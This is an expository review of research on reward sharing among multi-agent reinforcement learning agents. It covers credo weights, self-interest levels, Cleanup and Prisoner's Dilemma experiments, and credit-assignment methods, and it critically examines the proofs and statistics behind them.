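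In the ring, much of this shared reward goes to players whose cooperation doesn't benefit the giver. If each player instead gives a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation does benefit it, all of them can keep 3/4, however large the ring. Willis and colleagues call this higher figure the general self-interest level. Targeting doesn't help in the first game, because each player there depends equally on all the others. In a third game, where players on a circle affect one another less with distance, they can keep at least 3/7 by sharing only with their two nearest neighbours.

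Willis and colleagues find the best transfers in an arbitrary game by solving a linear programme, which chooses the share of its reward that each agent gives to every other. The programme maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps, subject to two conditions: each agent's shares sum to 1, and no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do. With n agents, the second condition must hold for 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' actions per agent, so the method suits only small groups. In their test, solving a 17-player game took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

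These results give a reason to use team weights that is unrelated to learning. A team weight makes an agent's reward depend on the rewards of a few others, which is efficient if those are the agents its actions affect. But disjoint teams do not fit every game. If the ring is divided into separate teams, at least one member of each team affects an outsider instead of a teammate. Overlapping pairs of neighbours do better. With b = 3, c = 1, a self weight of 0.2 and a weight of 0.4 on each of its two pairs, an agent gives its own reward an effective weight of 0.6 and each neighbour's 0.2. Cooperating then just breaks even in a ring of any size.

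### When more altruism adds a bad equilibrium

Apt and Schäfer prove that if the best outcome is an equilibrium at some value of α, it is also an equilibrium at every higher value. This doesn't show that putting more weight on the common good is always safe, because a game can have several equilibria and the result covers only the best one.

Economists and computer scientists therefore use two measures of efficiency. The price of stability compares the best possible outcome with the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy compares it with the worst. In congestion games, players choose among roads or other facilities that become slower with use. Apt and Schäfer cite an upper bound on the total delay in the best equilibrium of such games when delays are linear. The bound falls from twice the optimum to exactly the optimum as players go from selfish to fully altruistic. However, the worst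 equilibrium can get worse as players become more altruistic.

For example, two drivers each have their own road to work, which takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 if both do. Each could also take the other's road, but getting there adds 15 minutes. A selfish driver always does better on its own road, so both arrive in 10 minutes, which is the best outcome.

Now suppose that the drivers are on each other's roads, and each takes 25 minutes. A driver who returns to its own road would take 20 minutes but delay the other driver by 10. A selfish driver would return, but one who cares only about the mean would stay, because the total would rise from 50 minutes to 55. With a mixture of self and system weight, the driver stays whenever its self weight is below 1/3. The swapped roads are then a second equilibrium, with two and a half times the best total. Neither driver has reason to switch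 alone, although both would gain if they switched together.

Learning agents start from arbitrary behaviour and change their policies separately, so they may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria. Willis and colleagues insist on dominance for this reason. In their example, three players earn the highest total reward when exactly two of them cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5 of its reward and shares the rest equally, all three of the best outcomes are equilibria, but the players have no way of knowing who should defect. They can settle this by agreeing in advance on who will defect and designing the transfers around that choice, but each player can then keep only 3/11 of its own reward.

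### Estimating the threshold in learned games

None of these formulas applies directly to Cleanup, where cooperation is a matter of degree and takes many steps. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They first train one agent on its own reward and add others one at a time, so that the agents learn the environment and develop selfish habits where these earn more reward. They then lower s in stages and look for the value at which the selfish agents start cooperating.

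The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not significantly below the best total at any s. Willis and colleagues judge significance with Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, at a threshold of 0.1. They train five separate runs for 9,000 episodes at each stage.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as fewer remain and never regrow in a patch picked bare. With up to four selfish agents, the orchard survived. With five or more, the agents stripped it, probably because each bore a smaller part of the future loss. When they shared rewards, the mean total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level between these values. This result is compatible with the infinite selfishness level of the theoretical commons because the environments differ and a group can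 pass the statistical test without reaching the exact optimum.

For a seven-agent version of Cleanup, the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. An agent's own reward counts twice as much as any other agent's at 0.25, and two and a half times as much at 0.29. With six agents, the credo ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ also weights an agent's own reward two and a half times as much as any other agent's, so it is close to the estimated limit, although the two versions of the game differ in other ways.

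The estimate is rather fragile. The total was 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, with a p-value of 0.06, so s = 0.29 would have passed under the more usual threshold of 0.05. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only trained alone, the agents also learned to cooperate at an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The self-interest level is therefore better understood as the amount of sharing that gets agents out of selfish habits than as the minimum needed for any cooperation.

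Individual and group interests turned out to align in the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, although it looked like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones and letting the others spread them further. Agents that trained from the start in the full group of five earned low rewards because they failed to learn this. They ate almost only red mushrooms, since the benefit of eating green ones arrived many steps later.

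## What happened when the weights were varied

Radke and colleagues tested credo by giving every agent in a population the same weights, training the agents from scratch and measuring what they had learned. They varied the weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 combinations that add up to 1, including the full-sharing baseline, ⟨0, 0, 1⟩.

### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Radke and colleagues tested 25 agents in nine versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, combining three costs of cooperating (1, 2 and 3) with three probabilities of meeting a teammate (0.06, 0.2 and 0.5). They kept the benefit at b = 5 throughout. In each version they tried all 21 credos, with five random seeds each.

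The agents learned by deep Q-learning. Each agent had a neural network that took the partner's team number and estimated how much reward cooperating and defecting would each bring. The agent usually chose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes acted at random, so that it kept testing both. After each episode it adjusted the network using 32 interactions drawn from its memory. Each experiment lasted a million episodes.

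With c = 1 and ν = 0.2, fully self-weighted agents immediately learned to defect against everyone, and fully system-weighted agents learned to cooperate with everyone. Fully team-weighted agents quickly learned to cooperate with their teammates, and almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, whose rewards they did not share. Radke (2023) adds in his doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, that only one agent in all the trials learned to defect against outsiders, probably because of its random starting point, and that the others kept cooperating despite its defection.

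Fully team-weighted agents learned to cooperate in five of the nine versions, although the published analysis favours defection in eight. This is less surprising than it looks, because the analysis sets a stricter condition for cooperation than the rewards used in training. The next table uses the team mean from training to show how much a fully team-weighted agent's reward changes, on average, if it cooperates with all partners instead of defecting against all of them.

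| Chance of meeting a teammate | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

By this measure, cooperating with everyone yields more reward than defecting against everyone in two versions, and the same reward in a third. The agents therefore cooperated in at least two versions where defecting against everyone would have yielded more. In all nine versions, they would have received even more by helping teammates and defecting against outsiders.

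Mixed weights had roughly the effects expected from the incentives. Cooperation fell as the self weight rose, but with c = 1 agents still cooperated at a self weight of 0.2. At that self weight, they cooperated more when most of the remaining weight was on the team than when most was on the system, which fits the incentives because only the high team weight makes helping a teammate worthwhile. Cooperation also declined as the cost c rose. With ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, the gain from helping a teammate shrinks from 0.44 at c = 1 to 0.08 at c = 2 and becomes a loss of 0.28 at c = 3.

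### From one team to none

The earlier study of teams, by Radke and colleagues in 2022, varied the size of the teams instead of the weights. Its 30 agents were all on one team, not on teams at all, or split equally into 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 or 15 teams. With 15 teams, an agent met its only teammate in one round out of 15. The cost was always 1, and the benefit was 2, 5 or 10.

Agents earned more reward under every division into teams than they did without teams. With a benefit of 2, the rewards roughly followed the incentives. With a benefit of 5 or 10, agents in all six divisions earned about as much as they did in a single team where everyone shared all rewards. According to the published analysis, defection is the better choice in seven of these 12 cases. If the calculation uses the team mean and assumes that an agent treats all its partners alike, defection still yields more reward in four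 of them.

Radke and colleagues also followed the behaviour of five teams of six agents over time. Agents cooperated with their teammates from early on, whether the benefit was 2 or 5. They learned to defect against outsiders when the benefit was 2 and to cooperate with them when it was 5.

### Why agents also helped outsiders

In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues hypothesize that agents cooperated with outsiders because sharing made their rewards vary less and because meetings with teammates gave them strong positive feedback for cooperating. One can check parts of this hypothesis against the size of the rewards.

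In a team of five with c = 1, helping an outsider lowers a fully team-weighted agent's reward by only 0.2. Each agent earns 4 per round if everyone cooperates, so defecting against an outsider would raise an agent's reward by only 5%. With such a weak incentive, a learning algorithm could easily take a while to respond to it.

Averaging rewards across a team makes them steadier, but it also makes the loss from helping an outsider harder to detect. If each agent's partner cooperates half the time, as might happen early in training, an agent's raw reward has a standard deviation of about 2.5. Helping lowers that reward by 1, or 0.4 standard deviations. Averaging over five teammates reduces the standard deviation to about 1.1, but it reduces the loss to 0.2, which is only 0.18 standard deviations.

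Noise of this kind should only delay the discovery. If the other agents' behaviour stayed the same, trying each action in a few hundred meetings with outsiders would be enough to reveal a difference of 0.2, and the agents had several hundred thousand such meetings. Noise also favours neither action, so by itself it would leave some agents cooperating and others defecting, whereas nearly all of them cooperated.

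Feedback from teammates favors cooperation. Each agent uses one network for all five team numbers, so raising its estimate for cooperating with teammates may also raise its estimate for cooperating with outsiders. The results for five teams of six fit this idea. An agent lost one sixth of a point by helping an outsider whether the benefit was 2 or 5, but its gain from helping a teammate rose from 0.17 to 0.67, and agents started helping outsiders only when that gain was larger. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a larger benefit also makes the rewards noisier.

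The results for 15 teams of two are harder to explain. These agents received feedback from a teammate in only one round out of 15, and they lost half a point each time they helped an outsider. Yet when the benefit was 5, they earned about as much as a population that shared everything. Feedback from teammates would have to be very influential to outweigh 14 times as many meetings with outsiders.

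Cooperation between teams is probably a product of the learning process, and a different algorithm or a longer run might not produce it. Radke and colleagues' 2022 paper compares this cooperation to direct reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped them, but the game gives agents no reason to reciprocate. Helping an outsider lowers an agent's reward by the same amount whatever the outsider does, so an agent with accurate estimates would always defect against outsiders.

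### Rewards in Cleanup

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, full sharing sets the upper limit on performance, since the agents only have to learn to choose "cooperate". In Cleanup, they also have to divide the work between the river and the orchard. Radke and colleagues therefore did not assume that full sharing would perform best there, and they found that it did not.

Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts an agent's policy directly and limits the size of each adjustment to keep learning stable. They ran eight trials of each credo, each lasting 160 million steps (160,000 episodes), and took their results from the last quarter of training. The table shows the four credos for which they describe the agents' roles in detail. Those roles come from one trial of each credo, chosen to represent the most common behaviour.

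| Credo ⟨ψ, φ, ω⟩ | Mean reward per episode | Compared with full sharing | Roles in the chosen trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | 230.3 | – | four cleaners, two pickers |
| ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩ | 249.8 | +8% | less than two full-time cleaners' work, four main pickers |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 299.4 | +30% | two cleaners, four pickers |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | 305.5 | +33% | two cleaners, four pickers |

Of the 21 settings, agents earned the least when all the weight was on their own reward. Three more credos did at least 30% better than full sharing: ⟨0, 1, 0⟩, ⟨0, 0.8, 0.2⟩ and ⟨0.2, 0.6, 0.2⟩. Four of the best five credos put at least 0.6 on the team, and the fifth has a high system weight and a small self weight.

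An agent's effective weight on its own reward does not explain this ranking by itself. Among the best five credos, that weight ranges from 0.33 to 0.6. Full sharing (0.17) and ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩ (0.7) fall outside this range, but several credos inside it, such as ⟨0.2, 0.2, 0.6⟩ (0.4) and ⟨0.4, 0, 0.6⟩ (0.5), also missed the top five.

In Cleanup, the credo ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ produced the highest reward, although it gives agents a slight reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is partly because the same credo favours an agent's own reward more strongly in the larger population.

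### Who cleaned and who picked

With full sharing, too many agents cleaned the river. Four cleaned while two picked over 700 apples each. Radke and colleagues argue that the cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers that they had little incentive to pick apples themselves, so the population stayed in a good arrangement but not the best one.

Under full sharing, the agents still had an incentive to change roles. With two cleaners and four pickers, the total reward would have been higher, and every agent would have received a sixth of the improvement. This was probably hard to learn, because under full sharing an apple brings an agent the same reward whoever picks it. With ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, an agent gets more from the apples it picks itself, which is a much clearer signal that picking is worthwhile. In the trial with this credo, two agents cleaned instead of four. The other four picked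 about 600 apples each, and the cleaners still received enough reward from those apples to go on cleaning.

With weights ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩, the agents cleaned too little. Only one team divided its work fully, with one member in the river and the other in the orchard. In another team, one agent cleaned part of the time but also picked apples and relied on the first team's cleaner. Both members of the third team picked. The river was therefore dirtier, and the four main pickers collected just over 400 apples each.

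With ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, two teams each supplied a full-time cleaner. The higher team weight makes leaving the river less rewarding for a cleaner. Each apple it picks after leaving adds 0.6 to its reward, and each apple its partner loses because it left subtracts 0.4. Leaving therefore increases the cleaner's reward unless the partner loses at least 1.5 apples for every apple the cleaner picks. With ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩, the partner would have to lose at least 2.33. The cleaner's reward doesn't depend on other teams' losses in either case, so the third team can leave all the cleaning to the others.

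In the teams study, Radke and colleagues (2022) changed the teams instead of the weights and found the same roles. The six agents usually settled into two cleaners and four pickers, whether they were split into two teams of three or three teams of two, and the teams of two got there slightly sooner. Both arrangements earned more than a single team of six, by 33% according to Radke's thesis. In the trial shown without teams, five agents relied on a single cleaner, and few apples grew.

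These findings do not seem to depend on the environment's exact settings. Radke and colleagues also lowered the waste threshold from 40% to 20% and tried maximum apple growth rates of 2.5%, 10% and 20% instead of 5%. Two cleaners and four pickers remained the best combination they observed, and the same two team structures still performed best.

### How firm the Cleanup results are

The apple counts do not match the mean rewards in the best settings. Four pickers with 600 apples each would collect 2,400 apples, a mean of 400 for six agents, but the reported means are 305.5 and 299.4. With full sharing, by contrast, two pickers with slightly over 700 apples each give a mean of about 233, close to the reported 230.3. Mixing cannot cause the mismatch, because it does not change the total reward when all agents have the same credo.

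A likely explanation is that the apple counts come from one trial and the means from eight. In each of the two best settings, only three or four of the eight trials would have reached a mean of 400 if the rest had ended at the level of full sharing. Alternatively, most trials may have fallen somewhat short of 400, or the figure of 600 apples may describe a good stretch of the chosen trial. If only some trials reached 400, a small self weight or a high team weight makes agents more likely to find a good division of labour but doesn't guarantee it.

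Results also varied between trials with full sharing. In the teams study, a single team of six usually split into four cleaners and two pickers, but in two of the eight trials it split into three of each. The team earned a high reward in those two trials, though less than the populations with two or three teams.

Radke and colleagues describe the differences between credos as significant but give the credo means without confidence intervals. With 21 settings and eight trials each, the highest mean is probably partly due to luck. This matters most for ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, because none of the settings one step away from it is among the best five. The advantage of a high team weight is better supported, because the four settings in that group are all neighbours and the teams study, which does show 95% confidence intervals, found a similar gain with teams of three. But the two studies are not independent,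 because they come from the same researchers, use the same environment and learning algorithm, and both include three teams of two with all the weight on the team.

The comparison also depends on how well the algorithm suits full sharing. Radke and colleagues used the default version of PPO from the Cleanup software, with one learning-rate schedule for every credo. Full sharing might benefit from different settings, because it gives an agent a smaller and less informative reward for each apple it picks. Agents under full sharing might therefore be able to achieve more than the 230.3 reported here.

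### Individual preferences in a shared task

There is also evidence from tasks without a social dilemma. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) studied agents that all receive the same task reward but prefer different ways of doing the task. They compared the agents to musicians in an ensemble, who have their own tastes but must please a common audience.

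Each agent k learns from

αₖ × task reward + (1 − αₖ) × preference reward,

so that α = 1 means complete devotion to the task. The formula looks like a credo without teams, but the individual part is different. In Cleanup, an agent's individual reward comes from the same apples as everyone else's. Here it comes from a preferred policy. The agent first learns to imitate examples of that policy, and a second algorithm then works out a reward that would lead an agent to behave in this way.

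Durugkar and colleagues begin with a single-step game and ask when the best joint action for the task is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that an agent could gain g in preference reward by switching to another action, but this would lower the task reward by l. Switching does not pay if

α > g / (g + l).

With g = 1 and l = 3, for example, any α above 0.25 is enough. Each alternative action of each agent gives one such condition, and if the weights satisfy them all, the best joint action is an equilibrium. A similar argument underlies Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level. The argument shows that some weight on individual preferences need not prevent the best outcome, but it gives no reason to expect that this weight improves the outcome.

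The experiments found an improvement. In the first task, four predators chase one prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges are joined. They must surround it on all four sides to catch it. The task reward is +1 for a capture and −1 if the prey is still free after 100 steps, with no intermediate rewards. In the second task, four agents each play one of 12 notes at every step and try to form a sequence of valid chords without repetitions or inversions. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations of notes are valid chords.

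For each task, Durugkar and colleagues chose four types of preference and tested 23 of the 256 ways of assigning them to four agents, trying a range of weights with each assignment. Setting every α to 1 generally did not give the best results. The researchers then searched for good weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which weights to try next.

In the chase, the best of 34 training runs used weights of about ⟨0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35⟩ on the task reward. With these weights, the predators needed 17.68 steps on average to catch the prey, less than half as many as with the strongest baseline. In the chord task, the best of 29 runs used ⟨0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49⟩, and the result was more than three times better than with full weight on the task reward. Each set of weights had only one run, so choosing the best one probably exaggerates the gains somewhat.

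The preferences may have helped because they contained useful knowledge. Three of the four types of predator preferred policies that could already catch the prey. A reward for following such a policy gives guidance at every step, while the task reward arrives only at the end. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because an intermediate weight still did better than α = 1 when the preferred policy was to move at random, although performance was worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues also report checking that the gains did not come simply from a narrower search. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain the improvement and that more work is needed to establish when a preference helps.

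Radke and colleagues call the result for ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ comparable to this one and suggest that some self-focus may consistently improve group performance. The evidence for a general rule is thin. The best predators put about 80% of their weight on their own preferences, whereas the best Cleanup agents put 20% on their own rewards, and the individual rewards are of different kinds.

### Equal weights and equal teams

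In both of Durugkar and colleagues' tasks, the best weights differed between agents. In the chord task, two agents put nearly all their weight on the task, while the other two put only about half or two thirds on it. The published credo experiments could not have produced this result because all agents in a population had the same weights. Using the same weights may be a serious restriction in Cleanup, where the successful populations divided into cleaners and pickers. Cleaners earn nothing directly and depend on shared rewards, while pickers can learn from their own apples.

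In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Radke's thesis also gives whole teams different credos. For example, one population might contain a self-weighted team, three team-weighted teams and a system-weighted team. These experiments test which teams do well when they meet teams with different weights.

In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also give agents different weights. They study teams with several conflicting objectives, as in traffic control, and use a method that learns a separate set of preferences for each agent so that the agents make complementary trade-offs. They report better performance in several cooperative environments and prove that, under suitable conditions, differences in preferences improve the team's result. Their weights apply to the objectives of a cooperative task, not to individual and group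 rewards, so the finding supports trying unequal credos but does not show that they would work in a social dilemma.

All the teams within a population were also the same size. Radke and colleagues chose equal sizes to avoid complications in how agents interact, but this leaves out cases a designer may well face, such as one large team alongside several small ones. Team size matters even when all the teams are equal. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that some team structures help agents specialise and others do not, depending on the environment.

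## Why sharing every reward can make learning harder

Full sharing gives all agents the same goal, yet in Cleanup it produced less reward than a small self weight or a high team weight. Radke and colleagues look for the reason in their study of team size. They argue that in a larger reward-sharing group, an agent is more likely to receive some reward for useful work that the environment does not itself reward, but that reward is less informative about what the agent did.

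### Reward for unpaid work

Their simplest example has two locations, which one can think of as a switch and a store. An agent at the switch turns it on but earns nothing. An agent at the store earns a reward of r if the switch is on, after which an agent has to turn it on again. At each step, an agent either stays or moves to the other location.

An agent without teammates gets nothing when it visits the switch, so it has to connect the visit with a reward that arrives later. In a team of n that shares rewards equally, an agent visiting the switch immediately receives at least r/n if a teammate is at the store. If each teammate independently has probability ζ of not being in a position to collect a reward, the chance that at least one of them can collect is 1 − ζⁿ⁻¹. With ζ = 0.5, this chance is 50% in a team of two and 88% in a team of four.

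This is the core of Theorem 1, which states that in some environments, agents on larger teams are more likely to be rewarded for such useful actions. Radke and colleagues assume that agents start with random policies and explore every state, that the environment gives rewards during the episode and any agent can collect them, and that an agent without a team gets the lowest available reward for the useful action.

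The theorem concerns how often a reward follows the action, not how often the action causes it. Suppose every agent is equally likely to be at either location, and ignore cases where the switch is still on from an earlier step. In a team of two, a reward follows half of an agent's visits to the switch, and the team would not have received any of these rewards without the visit. In a team of four, a reward follows seven visits in eight, but only one visit in eight causes the reward, because another teammate is usually at the switch too.

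Radke and Tilbury make a similar argument about a population of N agents that each have a probability p of earning a reward at a given step. They give the chance that at least one agent earns a reward as 1 − pᴺ. If the agents' chances are independent, that is actually the chance that at least one agent earns nothing, and the correct formula is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1 and six agents, the correct formula gives 47% and the printed one gives 99.9999%. Both approach 1 as N grows, so the general point stands, but small groups can receive rewards much less often than the printed formula implies.

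### Less information about one's own actions

Radke and colleagues describe the opposite effect by measuring how much knowing an action helps predict the return that follows it. They compare the distribution of returns after one action with the distribution of returns across all the actions the agent might take in the same state. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If every action leads to the same distribution of returns, the agent cannot learn from those returns which action is better.

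They call a game "information-sparse" if the average of this measure stays below a small threshold ε for every initial policy, or if its variance across states and actions stays below a small threshold μ. The variance condition is questionable. If an agent has two equally likely actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, both actions are equally informative, so the variance is zero. The definition then classes the game as information-sparse, although it is very easy to learn.

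Lemma 1 states that the team's mean reward approaches a constant as the team grows. If the rewards of the n members are independent and each has variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. (The paper gives σ²/√n, which also approaches zero.) Independence is a strong assumption. In Cleanup, a dirty river lowers every agent's reward at once, and averaging cannot remove variation that all agents share.

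According to Theorem 2, the information in the game falls to zero as the team grows, but the proof has two problems. First, it equates information with the entropy of the team reward, modelled as a normal distribution, and that entropy goes to minus infinity, not zero, as the variance shrinks. Second, it measures what the whole team's behaviour reveals about the team reward, whereas an independent learner needs to learn what its own behaviour contributed.

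Suppose each agent earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The entropy of the team mean rises from 1 bit for one agent to 1.5 bits for two and 2.3 bits for six, while the information the mean provides about one agent's own reward falls from 1 bit to 0.5 and then 0.14. The theorem's conclusion therefore seems right for an individual agent, even though the quantity in the proof can move the other way.

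Even if the proof is correct, a limit shows only that some team size is too large. That size could be six or six thousand, so the result is of little use for judging small teams. Radke and colleagues suggest choosing the largest team that stays above both thresholds. However, the thresholds depend on the environment, and the researchers leave measuring them to future work. Their rule would also select the largest team that can still learn something, which may not be the team that earns the most reward.

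### How much of the signal is the agent's own

We can measure this dilution using the effective weights. If all raw rewards are independent and have the same variance, each one contributes to the variance of the mixed reward in proportion to the square of its effective weight. The share that comes from an agent's own reward is therefore the squared weight on that reward divided by the sum of all the agent's squared weights.

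| Credo ⟨ψ, φ, ω⟩ | Own share, six agents in pairs | Own share, 25 agents in fives |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | 100% | 100% |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 69% | 56% |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | 56% | 69% |
| ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ | 50% | 20% |
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | 17% | 4% |

A small self weight makes it much easier for an agent to estimate its own contribution. Among six agents with full sharing, five sixths of the variation in an agent's reward comes from the others. With a self weight of 0.2 and the remaining 0.8 on the system reward, less than half does. An agent with full sharing would need about 3.3 times as much experience as one with these weights to estimate its contribution with the same precision.

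Full sharing also makes rewards smaller, but this matters less because rescaling can correct it. With six agents, multiplying every reward by six restores the original size, and many training algorithms rescale rewards or their estimates automatically. Rescaling does not restore the agent's share of the signal, because it increases the noise by the same factor.

Policy-gradient methods estimate from experience how a small change in the policy would affect the reward. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple cooperative game, with two actions per agent, in which the chance that one such estimate points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the estimates also falls, so lower variance does not mean more reliable estimates in this game. The paper calls the game somewhat artificial, and the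 chance usually falls more slowly.

In a more typical approximation, an agent's updates contain noise from its own exploration and from each of the other N − 1 agents, so the total noise grows linearly with N. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports this growth in a controlled congestion game and concludes that training needs batches of data that grow with N. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a global reward need a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. It also shows that with local rewards, the number of examples can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of agents.

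The variance shares describe how well an agent can learn about its effect on its own raw reward, such as the reward for picking apples. Weighting that reward more heavily doesn't make the value of cleaning any clearer, because an agent benefits from cleaning only through shared rewards. A large variance share is therefore not enough for agents to do well in Cleanup. Agents trained only on their own rewards had the clearest possible signal about their own apples, but they earned the least.

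### Experiments with team size

Radke and colleagues tested their account by training single teams of different sizes. The first environment, 4-States, contains the switch, the store and two useless locations. An agent can stay or move to any other location, but one move in ten ends somewhere other than the intended location. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each action in each state. They chose actions at random 30% of the time.

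Larger teams can collect more reward here even if they act randomly, so Radke and colleagues measured reward as a fraction of the best possible for each team size. A lone agent reached 25.2% and failed to learn the value of visiting the switch. Two agents reached 66.5%, close to what one could expect when about a third of steps do not go as planned. Larger teams did worse. Their members visited the switch too often and the store too rarely, and their estimates for different actions became more alike, as expected from the dilution argument.

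In Cleanup, mean reward was highest for teams of two and four agents and slightly lower for teams of three. It generally declined as teams grew beyond four. Radke and colleagues also measured policy entropy, which is how random an agent's choice of action remains after training. Entropy was lowest in teams of two and tended to rise with team size, so agents in larger teams committed less firmly to particular roles.

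The maps of where agents earned their rewards show how the roles overlapped. In one trial with four agents, one cleaned the upper half of the river, one cleaned the lower half, and the other two picked apples. With six agents, three cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch. Since two cleaners can keep the river clean if they divide it well, the third would have been more useful in the orchard.

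In Neural MMO, a large simulated world, agents had to collect food and water from separate parts of the map. They earned a reward when the lower of their two supplies increased. A lone agent never learned to collect both, so it earned nothing. Teams of two, three and four did best, with some members specialising in food and others in water. In trials with five and nine agents, members gathered in the same areas and got in one another's way.

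These results fit the theory, but the Cleanup and Neural MMO experiments do not isolate the effect of sharing rewards. Each team was alone in its environment, so a larger team also meant more agents on the same map. In Cleanup, more agents divide a limited supply of apples, so the mean reward can fall even if everyone learns equally well. In Neural MMO, teammates shared food and water as well as rewards, which made the task easier for a pair than for a lone agent. The earlier Cleanup experiments are better evidence because they kept the population at six and changed only how the agents shared rewards.

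In another test, 30 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents learned to cooperate when they had just one teammate, even though they met that teammate in only 3% of rounds. When all 30 shared one reward, the mean reward approached 2, the same as for random play. This is hard to reconcile with the credo experiments, where 25 agents with full sharing and the same b and c learned to cooperate with everyone. Five extra agents seem unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the learning settings or the length of training may matter more here than group size.

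### Could better credit assignment replace partial sharing?

All these agents were independent learners, so partial sharing may help only because it makes up for a crude learning method. Agents with full sharing might do at least as well if they had a better way to work out which agent caused each reward. Researchers have developed several such methods.

A difference reward is the group's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken some default action, so anything that agent did not influence cancels out. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) applies a similar idea to future rewards. A central critic estimates the value of the agents' joint action and subtracts the average value over all the actions one agent could have taken while the others' actions stayed the same. According to *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement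 Learning* (2022), subtracting this average reduces the variance of the updates without changing their expected direction.

Value decomposition learns how the agents' individual values combine into a value for the whole team. In QMIX, a well-known version, the team value never falls when an individual value rises. So if each agent chooses the action with its highest individual value, together they choose the joint action with the highest team value.

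Partial reward decoupling is the closest alternative to credo. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with three factory robots. One puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another puts car bodies on it, and a third assembles the cars. The first two affect the third robot's reward but not each other's. When the wheel robot updates its policy, it can therefore ignore the car-body robot's reward, which only adds noise to the update without changing its expected direction.

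The method learns which agents affect one another and can revise what it has learned at every step. Its goal is still the group's total reward. Credo also reduces the noise from other agents' rewards, but by changing the agent's incentives.

Freed and colleagues compared decoupling with COMA, purely individual rewards and full sharing. One task was a social dilemma for two teams. An agent could often reach the other team's goal area sooner than its own, but entering it penalised every member of that team. Agents with individual rewards learned a poor strategy, and decoupling reached a higher reward than full sharing. In another task, 30 agents worked in pairs and each agent's reward depended only on its partner's progress. Decoupling again did better than full sharing, and late in training the variance of its updates was less than a tenth as large.

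Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) later combined decoupling with PPO in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their most successful version multiplies each agent's reward by a learned weight between zero and one, which resembles a matrix of effective weights that changes from step to step. Across seven tasks, the only competing method to beat it was QMIX, in a game about pressure plates. These experiments support the objection by showing that an agent can get a clearer signal without becoming selfish.

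But decoupling helps only if most agents do not affect one another, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it may bring little improvement when interactions are dense. Cleanup may be such a case, because waste in the river affects how many apples everyone can pick. Radke and colleagues did not train agents with any of these methods in their study of team size, so it is unclear whether full sharing would still lag behind with them.

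### What these methods require

Radke and colleagues reply that value decomposition relies on a fully cooperative population, access to the agents' learning algorithms and a separate training phase. The difference rewards in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek, 2020) need either a known reward function or a network that learns to predict it. Partial reward decoupling normally uses a separate reward stream for each agent and a critic that takes every agent's states and actions as input.

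Computing a mixed reward requires only the raw rewards, so agents can keep their observations, actions and learning algorithms private. This helps in populations without a single designer, but it doesn't show that partial sharing is better for a designer who controls every agent, as Radke and colleagues did in their experiments. Such a designer could reasonably try full sharing with a better credit method first.

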